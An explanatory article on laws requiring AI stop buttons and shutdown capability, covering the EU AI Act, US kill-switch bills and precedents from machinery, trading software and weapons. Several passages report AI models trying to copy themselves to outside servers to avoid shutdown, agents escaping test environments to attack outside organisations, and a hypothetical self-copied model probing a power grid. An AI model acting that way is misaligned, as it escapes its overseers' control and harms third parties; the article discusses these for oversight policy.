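# Legal mandates for stop buttons and full-shutdown capability in AI systems

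## How an AI system is stopped, and what a law can require

A shutdown mandate is a legal rule that requires someone to be able to halt an AI system, or to halt one when a public authority orders it. There are few such rules so far. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024 with duties that take effect in stages, requires a stop button or a similar procedure for "high-risk" systems, meaning AI in sensitive uses such as hiring or critical infrastructure. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which contained a broader shutdown duty, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 and still pending, would require the largest AI companies to keep a means of shutting their systems down and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. Its sponsor, Representative Ted Lieu,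 wants it passed before the current Congress ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

"Kill switch", the popular name for this shutdown capability, is slightly misleading because there is no physical switch. A company that had to shut a system down would disable or throttle a number of technical processes, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). Which processes, and what remains afterwards, depends on how the AI system runs.

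### Weights, inference and agents

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights. The developer, the organisation that trains the model, starts with more or less random numbers, runs huge quantities of text and other data through the model, and repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the outputs are good. This is very expensive for the most powerful systems, and the House bill covers only systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing. The weights do nothing while they are stored on a disk, but anyone with access can copy the file, and whoever holds a copy can run the model on suitable hardware.

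Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference. A computer loads the model's weights into the memory of specialised chips and uses them to calculate an output from an input such as a question, usually one small piece of text at a time. Inference does not change the weights. A company with a popular model runs it on many chips, often in several data centres, so thousands of unrelated customers may depend on the same weights at the same moment.

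An agent is a model joined to software that lets it take actions, such as running code or using accounts, over many steps. The software sends the model a goal and a description of the situation, and the model outputs an action to take. The software carries out the action and sends back the result as the next input. This repeats until the task is finished or someone stops the process. By July 2025, people had tried agents on online shopping, software development, cyberattacks and the control of robots, with some success, according to an analysis of a state bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025).

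Such a loop can be stopped at several points. If the developer stops inference, the model produces no further actions for any customer. If the customer halts the software around the model, only this agent stops. If an administrator cancels the agent's passwords, the model keeps producing outputs, but they no longer affect the systems those passwords protected. The House bill distinguishes some of these measures. It lists stopping inference, terminating users' access, suspending a particular account, and shutting the technology down, but it does not define the last.

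None of these cuts undoes what the agent has already started. A command it sent a second earlier still arrives, and a program it launched on another machine keeps running. A good stop therefore has to leave the system, and whatever it was controlling, in a safe state, where neither does further harm. Reaching that state is trivial for a chatbot but may be most of the work in stopping machinery.

Stopping a model ends the calculation but leaves the file of weights in place, so the operator can start the model again. Deleting the weights removes that file, and if no other copy exists, the model is permanently lost. The House bill favors reversible shutdown. It would require a company that receives a shutdown order to preserve the weights and the telemetry, which is the automatic record of what the system did. Investigators may need the model to work out what went wrong, and a company that wins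 its appeal needs to be able to switch it back on. However, while the weights are preserved, someone can restart the model or steal the file. Deletion would not fully solve this problem, because it would not affect other copies.

### One electricity company and four kinds of copy

A hypothetical regional electricity company uses an AI agent in its control room. The agent reads sensor data from the substations, forecasts demand, and opens and closes switches on the network to route power around faults. The company is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. An engineer on each shift is the overseer, who watches the system and steps in when needed. The model inside the agent comes from a developer in another city, and there are four kinds of copies of it.

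- The hosted copy runs on servers that the developer controls. The control-room agent sends its inputs there and receives the outputs.
- The licensed copy runs in a cloud company's data centre, under a contract with the developer. The electricity company pays for access to it as a backup, and its agent switches over automatically if the developer's own service fails.
- The downloaded copy began as a smaller version, which the developer made by cutting down the full model and training what was left. The developer published those weights for anyone to download, which makes the small version an open-weight model. A repair contractor trained it further on old fault reports and now runs it on a computer in a depot, where it plans the crews' work.
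- The last copy is stolen or self-copied. Either an intruder took the full weights from the developer, or an agent working inside the developer's systems copied them out. The developer has not found out which. The copy now runs on a rented server abroad, and the electricity company's network is one of the things it is probing for weaknesses.

The contractor's version is a derivative, a term that covers plain copies of a model as well as versions made by further training or by combining the model with other software.

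The developer has less control over each successive copy on this list. It can shut down the hosted copy without help. To stop the licensed copy, it needs either the cloud company's help or a technical means of withdrawal that the two agreed on beforehand. It has no connection to the depot and probably does not know that the depot exists. This difficulty is common with published weights. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, found misuse harder to prevent and trace for open-weight models in particular. The developer would have to find the rented server before it could stop the copy running there.

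Legislators have begun to address self-copying in their bills. The House bill counts a system that gains unauthorised access to its own weights as a loss-of-control scenario. In the press release that announced the bill, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, said that advanced models in controlled tests had tried to copy themselves onto outside servers to avoid a shutdown. Such attempts fall some way short of a model successfully copying itself outside a test.

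### Four things a law can do

People use "kill switch" for different legal rules. In Kuang (2026), *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, it means something that developers would have to include in their programs. DW uses it mainly for the government's authority to order a company to shut a model down. These are two of four separate rules, and a country can have any one of them without the others.

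A law can regulate design by requiring whoever supplies the system to build it so that an overseer can stop it in use, which is the EU's approach. In the control room, this would mean a button that halts the agent and hands the network switches back to the engineer. Suppose the law requires nothing more, and a fault in the model affects every customer's agent at once. The engineer can stop hers, but no one has a duty to be able to stop all the others, so each runs until its own overseer notices and presses the button. Noticing is a separate problem from stopping, and the *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), whose companion report on agents sets out principles for managing their risks, lists interruptibility and human oversight separately. That seems right, because an engineer who is watching closely may have no button, or she may have one but be asleep when the fault occurs.

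Alternatively, the law can require the developer to keep a shutdown capability, the technical ability to stop the system whether or not anyone ever uses it. According to the summary of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, the vetoed SB 1047 would have required a developer to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began to train a covered model. Suppose the hypothetical developer can take the hosted copy offline everywhere in ten minutes. The engineer in the control room still has no stop button. She has to telephone the developer and wait while it weighs her substations against the needs of every other customer, because a duty to have the capability does not oblige the developer to use it. If the developer does shut down the hosted copy, the agent may continue with the licensed copy, as the electricity company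 set it up to do in an outage.

Disclosure is a much weaker requirement. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed an amendment to SB 53, a transparency bill that later became law, to make large developers disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control in a critical incident. The committee's analysis described this as "a disclosure requirement only" that, unlike SB 1047, did not oblige a developer to maintain the ability. Under a rule like that, the developer in the example could comply in full by publishing the sentence "We have no means of shutting this model down." The electricity company might read it and buy from someone else, and legislators would learn where the gaps were, but there would still be no means of shutting the model down.

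The remaining option is to give a public authority the power to issue a shutdown order, a binding instruction to stop a system. But the developer may not have the means to obey it. For example, it might receive an order and discover that it has no procedure for withdrawing the licensed copies. Its staff might then spend two days finding out which of the cloud company's machines run those copies, while the agent, running on its backup, keeps opening and closing switches.

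In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export control law to order the developer Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarizes an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, reports that the order amounted to a shutdown for everyone because Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality at scale. Anthropic could switch the models off entirely but lacked the finer control that the order called for, and no US law had required it to have either capability.

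The House bill has separate subsections for the duty to maintain shutdown tools and the power to order their use. A company could violate the duty without ever receiving an order, by letting its tools decay. It could also keep excellent tools but refuse an order to use them. The bill's duties fall on large companies that offer AI systems to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them. It would do little for the engineer in the control room, because it doesn't require anyone to provide a stop button there.

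### Why legislators took it up

These proposals stem from the worry that an AI system may act against its instructions or obstruct people who try to stop it. Lieu justified the bill by saying that powerful systems "can go rogue" and "even resist human intervention". According to his press release, nothing currently requires the developers of such models to maintain a working ability to intervene. Companies have promised to show new models to the US authorities before release, but DW pointed out that the commitment is voluntary and includes no kill switch.

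Kuang reported that in the summer of 2026 agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments, reached the open internet and attacked outside organisations. OpenAI acknowledged that its own agents had compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The immediate damage was limited, but *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) noted that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse, which is why the example uses an electricity company.

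The alarm changed some positions. In September Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 two years earlier, asked state agencies to recommend how California might require a kill switch, although his order did not itself require one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a survey in which half of US adults thought that AI development should pause. Lieu's office cited another in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. That result deserves some caution because a sponsor chose the poll, and it is easy to support an off switch before anyone has specified what it would turn off. By November, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) was reporting renewed calls for kill switches as concern about rogue agents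 grew.

Klaassen and Frazier fairly complain that it remains unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what it would shut off, and when it would be justified. These complaints are part of a larger question about what any shutdown law secures. A rule may guarantee that an engineer can shut a system down without guaranteeing that the services depending on it will keep running. Regulators also need some way to verify that a shutdown mechanism works, since a developer may claim that it can take its hosted copy offline in ten minutes without ever having tried this with real customers connected. Finally, the duty may cover only the developer's own servers and perhaps the cloud company's, while copies on an on-site computer or a rented server abroad keep running.

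## Emergency-stop rules for machines and trading software

Lawmakers required stop mechanisms long before they turned to AI. European law has required emergency stops on factory machines for decades. Financial regulators expect trading firms to be able to cancel their software's orders, and the US military has a policy on deactivating autonomous weapons. The AI proposals resemble these older rules in several ways, but it is much less clear how an inspector would check that an AI agent can be stopped. With a factory machine, the inspector can press the button and see whether it stops.

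### Machinery

The European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC* (2006), the machinery law now in force, requires manufacturers to fit nearly every machine with at least one emergency stop that workers can see and reach quickly. The European Commission describes the device as a control that gives a stop command, plus the parts needed to stop the hazardous functions as quickly as possible "without creating any further risks". Once someone presses the button, the stop command stays in effect until a person deliberately releases it. Releasing it must not restart the machine, only make a restart possible. The directive exempts hand-held and hand-guided machines, and machines that an emergency stop would not make safer, for instance because it would not stop them any faster.

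As adopted, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) will replace the directive in January 2027 and keep the emergency-stop requirement under the same section number.

Under the directive, an emergency stop backs up other safeguards and may not replace them. Manufacturers must first design hazards out of the machine as far as possible, then add protection, such as guards, against the risks they could not eliminate. Only then may they rely on telling users about the remaining risks and any training or protective equipment these call for. They must also plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse. A manufacturer therefore cannot leave a blade exposed and make up for it with a stop button. This is sensible because a guard protects people who are unaware of the danger, while a button does nothing until somebody notices the danger and reaches the button, which may be too late to prevent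 an injury. For the electricity company's control-room agent, the same principle would mean restricting which network switches it can open before considering how to halt it.

The directive leaves most of the engineering to technical standards. BSI's *BS EN ISO 13850:2015* (2015), the British edition of the international standard on emergency stops, sets functional requirements and design principles that apply whatever type of energy the machine uses. Leuze, which sells safety equipment, lists some practical rules. The button must be red on a yellow background, and people must be able to recognise and operate it without thinking. It must also stop the entire machine, unless doing so would cause hazards.

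Stopping can cause hazards because machines come to rest in different ways. IEC 60204-1, the standard for machines' electrical equipment, sorts stops into three categories:

- Category 0 cuts the power to the moving parts at once, and the machine comes to rest however it can.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a halt under control, using its power to brake, and then cuts the power.
- Category 2 also halts the machine under control but leaves the power on, so that a robot arm, for example, can hold its position.

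An emergency stop must either cut power immediately (category 0) or use power to stop the machine and then cut it (category 1), since a machine that still has power may move again. The better choice depends on the machine. A heavy drum might spin for minutes after a power cut, but its own motor could brake it in seconds.

If the engineer cuts off the control-room agent's outputs halfway through a switching sequence, the stop resembles category 0 and may leave a neighbourhood without electricity. A category 1 stop would let the agent complete or reverse the sequence and hand the switches back to her before it shut down. But this relies on the agent behaving well while it stops, which is a poor assumption if she pressed the button because it was misbehaving. Machine builders face a similar problem, and usually run the stop through safety circuits that do not depend on the ordinary control program.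 An AI system would likewise need simple, separate software that can bring the network to a safe state without relying on the model.

Manufacturers have to show that they comply with the new regulation. Its annexes, as listed by the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA, cover technical documentation, a declaration of conformity and several routes to that declaration, ranging from the manufacturer's own production controls to an examination of the machine type. Because the declaration is about a physical machine, anyone who doubts it can press the stop button and time how long the machine takes to stop.

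### Trading software

Trading algorithms are a closer precedent for AI than presses are, because they are software and act faster than people can follow. Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which is in force, requires investment firms that use such algorithms to have a "kill functionality". In an emergency, the firm must be able to immediately cancel any orders that have not yet gone through, including those from individual traders and trading desks, on one trading venue or on all of them. The firm must also be able to trace each order to the algorithm and the person or client responsible, since otherwise it could not cancel only one algorithm's orders.

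*Kill functionality* (2017), from the EU's securities markets regulator, ESMA, says that a firm with several trading systems can use a mixture of switches and procedures instead of a single button, as long as a single decision can immediately withdraw all its orders or any subset of them. Where there is a button, ESMA wanted gradual procedures around it, because a sudden mass withdrawal might itself disrupt the market. This seems a good model for regulating AI developers, whose hosted systems may run in several data centres. The law would specify what a single decision has to achieve, and the developer would decide how to implement it.

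The regulation's opening chapter, *General Organisational Requirements*, requires compliance staff to have either direct access to the kill functionality or contact with someone who has it at all times. Before a firm deploys or substantially updates an algorithm, the European Commission requires it to have clear methods for developing and testing the algorithm. Every year the firm must also assess and validate its own systems, including a stress test with twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. The kill functionality is among the controls that must withstand this test. Firms must run these tests without affecting live trading, so they don't test the kill functionality on live orders.

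If a trading firm's own kill switch fails, the exchange can stop accepting the firm's orders. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to have arrangements for suspending access and to set out their members' obligation to operate a kill functionality. AI agents generally have no equivalent outside safeguard, because they act through email, cloud accounts, payment systems and whatever else their users have connected, and no single intermediary sees all of that activity.

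US regulators put more weight on prevention. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. It requires brokers with direct access to the markets to have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders and orders that would exceed pre-set credit or capital limits. Brokers must keep a written description of these controls and review them at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule. In its first enforcement action under the rule, the SEC (2013) obtained a $12 million settlement from Knight Capital.

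### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes in detail how a US broker lost control of its software. Knight accounted for roughly a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. It settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

The fault lay in an automated router that split customers' large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent these to the exchanges. In late July 2012 Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers to prepare for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still held Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

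Power Peg originally stopped sending child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter this relied on and did not retest the old function. So when orders with the reused setting reached the eighth server on 1 August, that server sent child orders continuously, no matter how many shares Knight had already bought or sold. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares.

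Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted. This is only an average, because Knight realised the loss on the positions it was left holding, but each extra minute added nearly 90,000 unwanted trades. The fault also affected other investors. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume.

From about 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen did not display limits or raise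 alarms, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account collected positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where these were coming from.

Knight's staff then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. The firm had no procedures for halting it when it behaved abnormally or for guiding staff through a serious incident. In one attempted fix, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made things worse, because those servers also still contained Power Peg, which incoming orders now activated.

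Presumably somebody could have disconnected the router much earlier, but the SEC criticized Knight for not giving technology staff clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. A law requiring only that Knight be able to stop its router might have changed very little that morning. An automatic cut-off tied to the firm's capital would probably have helped far more. Knight already had a similar control that shut down certain strategies of one trading group when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits, but had not extended it to the router.

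Knight's compliance records are a discouraging example of self-certification. When the market access rule took effect in 2011, the firm assessed itself and concluded that it complied. It mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error the chief executive had not noticed.

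The kill functionality that the EU later required would have helped Knight only in part. Article 12 covers unexecuted orders, but Knight's main problem was the 4 million trades it had already made. Cancelling unexecuted orders would also have achieved little while the router kept sending more. Knight was still in serious trouble after the router stopped, because it held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and owed about $3.15 billion of others it had not meant to sell.

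### Autonomous weapons

The U.S. Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) binds the department itself. It covers semi-autonomous weapons and weapons that can select and engage targets without further human input. The AI principles it incorporates include "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

The directive's more specific rules are narrower than this suggests. A weapon must complete its engagement within the time and area that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off without anyone having to press a button, or obtain further input from the operator. The controls must also give trained operators clear procedures for deactivating the system's functions. However, the directive does not require someone to watch over every autonomous weapon in action. It defines "operator-supervised" weapons, which let a person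 intervene and end an engagement, as only one type of autonomous weapon.

Testing requirements are much more demanding for autonomous weapons than for trading software. The Department of Defense must test the weapons under realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt, and must test them again after software changes to confirm that critical safety features still work. Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before deployment, though the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the approvals in cases of urgent military need.

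The Pentagon may already have issued a new version of the directive. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on President Trump's June 2026 memorandum confirms that he ordered an update. LexBlog's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) puts the deadline at 90 days, which ran out in early September. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending in late July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since. Congress may also legislate. Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill would require methods for intervention or termination, along with fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. That draft is pending, and the House version leaves more to the Pentagon.

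LexBlog reports that, under the same memorandum, contracts must ensure that no commercial entity or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" the government's national security AI systems. The company that built a system should therefore not be able to turn it off, even though a commander should. The military has reason to want this, because a vendor might use a remote switch during a dispute, or an enemy might get hold of it. But a general duty on developers to be able to stop every copy of their models could then conflict with their defence contracts.

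### What a general-purpose agent lacks

An emergency stop on a press is easy to test because the press makes only a few movements. The manufacturer can list them, identify the dangerous ones and measure how long each takes to stop, and the results hold until someone modifies the machine. Trading software behaves in more varied ways, but all its orders go to known venues, and the firm can count how many remain open. The U.S. Department of Defense requires military AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to be tested within them.

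A general-purpose agent has no such list. The developer does not know whether a customer will connect it to a calendar or a substation, and the agent may write and launch new programs during a task. A successful stop test on an agent booking flights reveals very little about stopping one that is rerouting electricity. The military has begun to face this problem too. Directive 3000.09 excludes cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole kill chain, the process that runs from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system.

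It also helps to know who will press the stop button. A machine's operator usually stands beside it, and a control room has an engineer. European trading firms must keep their compliance staff in contact with whoever controls the kill functionality. But many AI agents run in the background or overnight with no one watching.

The safe state is probably the hardest thing to define in advance. For most presses it means standing still, and for a trading firm it means having no open orders, although Knight's experience shows how incomplete that definition can be. For an AI agent it depends on what the agent was doing when it was stopped. The EU AI Act refers to a halt "in a safe state" without defining it.

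The control-room agent is one of the easier cases. The electricity company knows which switches the agent can reach and who is on shift, and its engineers can decide beforehand what state a stop should leave the network in. They could then rehearse the stop on a simulated network and measure how long it took. The company can do this because it has given the agent one job, whereas the developer supplies the underlying model for any job and so has nothing comparable to rehearse.

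## The stop button in the EU AI Act

Most of the European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use, such as screening job applicants or running a power network. That makes a stop rule easier to write than it would be for a model that could do any job. The Act's stop rule is in Article 14, on human oversight. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but the EU postponed Article 14 in July 2026, and it will now apply from 2 December 2027 at the earliest.

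### Article 14, phrase by phrase

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, starts with a general requirement that providers design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. A provider is whoever places a system on the market under its own name. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse.

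Paragraph 4 requires that the overseer be able to understand the system well enough to notice anomalies, stay aware that people tend to over-rely on its output, interpret that output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. Under point (e), the last on the list, the overseer must also be able to "intervene in the operation" of the system or interrupt it using "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it "to a halt in a safe state".

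Article 14 allows a "similar procedure" in place of a stop button, so a provider does not have to supply an actual button. Cancelling the agent's password for the network controls could count, and so perhaps could phoning a colleague who cancels it. Machine builders have far less freedom, because they must fit a red device on a yellow background within a worker's reach. Article 14 also sets no time limit, although a very slow stop might not amount to effective oversight. European trading firms, by contrast, must be able to cancel their orders immediately.

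The phrase "intervene or interrupt" is even looser. Read literally, the "or" would let a provider offer a way to correct individual actions but no way to stop the whole system. That reading seems wrong for agents, because point (d) already covers overriding outputs, so point (e) would add very little. The literal reading may be adequate for software that produces a score on request.

The provider must provide each of these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". It might argue that a tool that scores one document at a time needs no stop button, since the overseer can stop sending documents. That argument would be hard to make for an agent that operates switches by itself, because paragraph 3 requires the strength of the oversight measures to match the system's risks, context and level of autonomy.

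Article 14 also requires only that the overseer be "enabled" to stop the system. It does not specify when she should do so or how sure she has to be. If she watched the control-room agent black out a district and did not press the button, the provider would still have complied with point (e). The article has no rule for stopping a system comparable to its rule for systems that identify people at a distance from their faces or other biometric data. Deployers of those systems may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, border and asylum work.

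### What the provider and the deployer each owe

If a software vendor builds the control-room agent around the developer's model and sells it under its own name, the vendor is the provider and the electricity company is the deployer. This is true even if the vendor is outside Europe, because the Act covers anyone who places a system on the EU market (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

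Article 14 lets the vendor build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. So the vendor could include a halt command in the agent, or instruct the electricity company to give the agent its own switching-system account, which the engineer can disable. The separate account is probably the better safeguard because disabling it works even if the agent's software has failed, but the electricity company has to set it up first.

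*Article 26*, in the European Commission's online text, requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An engineer who needs a manager's permission before halting an agent arguably lacks the necessary authority, even if she has a stop button. The deployer otherwise remains free to organise its own resources, so the Act does not limit how many agents one engineer may watch.

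Some deployers apparently do not realise that they have these duties. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, an adviser describes clients who regard these duties as the vendor's job. That is one consultant's experience, but the mistake is easy to make. If the vendor has left the stop button for the deployer to install and the deployer thinks the vendor has dealt with it, the engineer will have no button to press.

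Article 26 requires the deployer, as an organisation, to suspend use of a system if it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions. "Risk" here means, roughly, a threat to health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is acceptable for the system's purpose. The deployer must also inform the regulator and the provider or distributor without undue delay. The duty to suspend use is more useful in the hours and days after somebody has recognised a problem than in the first minute. It also does not expressly cover a system that became dangerous because staff ignored the instructions. A separate duty to report serious incidents immediately does not mention halting the system.

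### Which systems need a stop

Article 6 of the Act sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk, which the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains. The first covers AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if product law requires an outside body to assess the product. Medical devices and lifts are examples. The second covers a closed list of uses in Annex III, in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. A system in one of these areas qualifies this way only if its use is listed.

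The guidelines are a draft from May 2026 and will not be binding even in their final form. The final version was due by the end of the year, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026). Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national regulators will presumably follow the Commission's reading until a court rejects it.

A provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a human reviewer. The European Commission reasons that human involvement does not change what a system is for. This is sensible, because otherwise a provider could argue that it need not equip the overseer because she is present.

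The Act exempts Annex III systems that only do minor work around a decision. The exemption covers narrow procedural tasks, improvements to work that a person has already finished, checks for patterns in past decisions, and preparatory tasks. The provider decides whether a system qualifies, but it must document its reasoning and can never use the exemption for a system that profiles people. The Commission would also assess linked agents together if their combined work serves a high-risk purpose, so a vendor could not avoid the stop button requirement by splitting a hiring agent into modules that each look harmless.

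General-purpose agents are harder to classify because they have no single use. The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. If a provider presents an agent as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. For example, forbidding recruitment in the terms of service would not exclude that use if the company's advertisements show the agent sorting CVs.

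If the final guidelines keep this approach, many ordinary office agents will need an Article 14 stop because of how their providers advertise them. Some providers will probably find it cheaper to rewrite the advertisements. A customer who uses such an agent for recruitment anyway may take on the provider's duties, including the duty to enable a stop.

### Models without a fixed use

Article 14 applies to systems, so it does not cover a model on its own. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, do not require a stop button for the model. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, which broadly means that it is among the most capable, the provider must also evaluate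 it, reduce its risks, protect it against intruders and report serious incidents.

Developers that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for such models agree to assess the risk of loss of control, which the Code defines partly as people losing the ability to shut a model down. They also commit to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model if its risks are unacceptable, but they do not specifically promise to maintain a tested shutdown switch.

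The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the Code's commitment to divide responsibility for four tasks within the company: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people responsible must get suitable staff, money, information and computing power. Knight Capital's technicians had no clear guidance on when to disconnect their router. A developer that took this commitment seriously would at least know who should make that decision. But the commitment concerns systemic risk in general, and a company could allocate all four tasks without discussing an emergency stop.

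### New dates, same words

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. Many guides to the Act still give the old dates. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14 or Article 26.

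The EU's main reason was that the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus bought time but made mostly cosmetic changes. Someone who thinks the stop rule is too weak could make the same complaint about the Omnibus, since it resolved none of the ambiguities in point (e).

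The delay also enlarges an exemption for existing systems. High-risk systems that are on the market before the new dates are exempt from the rules until their design changes significantly. The European Union specified that the exemption covers the whole product line, so a vendor that lawfully sells the first copy of a recruitment tool in November 2027 can go on selling identical copies for years without a stop procedure. AI products change quickly, so the exemption may not last long. Replacing the underlying model would probably count as a significant change and a small bug fix probably would not, but many changes between those two are harder to classify. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

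The Omnibus also removed machinery from the direct scope of Article 14. An AI system that controls a factory press will instead fall under the new machinery regulation, which also covers the press's ordinary emergency stop. The Commission must add requirements to that regulation that reflect those in the AI Act, and these should apply by 2 August 2028.

### What counts as a safe state

The Act does not define "safe state". The Commission's original 2021 proposal included the stop button but did not specify the state in which the system should halt. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 added the phrase, along with an exception for cases where human interference would increase the risks or would harm the system's performance, judged by the state of the art. The final 2024 text kept the safe state but dropped the exception.

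The risk part of the exception addressed a real problem, since stopping some systems midway is more dangerous than letting them finish. But a provider could easily have abused the performance part, because almost any interruption harms performance. Without the exception, a provider that thinks a stop would be dangerous has to either design a safer one, which is what the Act should encourage, or argue that an interruption is not "appropriate and proportionate" for its system.

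As it now stands, the phrase "safe state" in Article 14 has two defensible readings. On the narrow reading, only "the system" comes to a halt, so only the software has to end up in good order, with no commands waiting to go out and no half-written records. The broader reading also covers whatever the system was controlling. It seems better because Article 14 exists to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and closing a program cleanly does little for the patients of a hospital that has lost power. Safety engineers also use the term for the condition of the equipment under control, and the drafters probably borrowed it from them.

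However, the broad reading would be hard to comply with for a provider that sells the same software to hundreds of customers. It also works poorly where the harm is to people's rights, because there may be no machine to stop. The European Commission could settle some of these questions. Its May draft covers only classification, but the Commission plans further guidelines on the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those in Article 14.

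### A recruitment tool

A stop button can achieve little in software that screens CVs. Such software is almost certainly high-risk, since Annex III lists recruitment and selection. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, tools may count as high-risk if they materially influence an employment decision, even when a person makes the final choice. The exemption for minor tasks is unlikely to apply, because the European Commission does not regard scoring or ranking as a narrow procedural task, and a tool that predicts how well applicants would do the job is profiling them.

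Suppose a supermarket chain has used such a tool on 3,000 applicants over ten weeks when a recruiter notices that it marks down anyone with a gap in their employment history. She switches it off in a few seconds, but this does nothing for the 2,000 people the chain has already rejected, and most of the jobs have been filled.

The overseer's power to reverse an output is more useful, but she first has to find out which applicants the fault affected. Article 26 helps a little by requiring deployers to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. The chain must also have told applicants that it was using a high-risk system. Once the chain suspects a risk to applicants' rights, it must suspend the tool and notify the regulator and the supplier. Article 26 does not require it to tell the rejected applicants about the fault or reconsider them, though other laws, such as those on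 discrimination, might.

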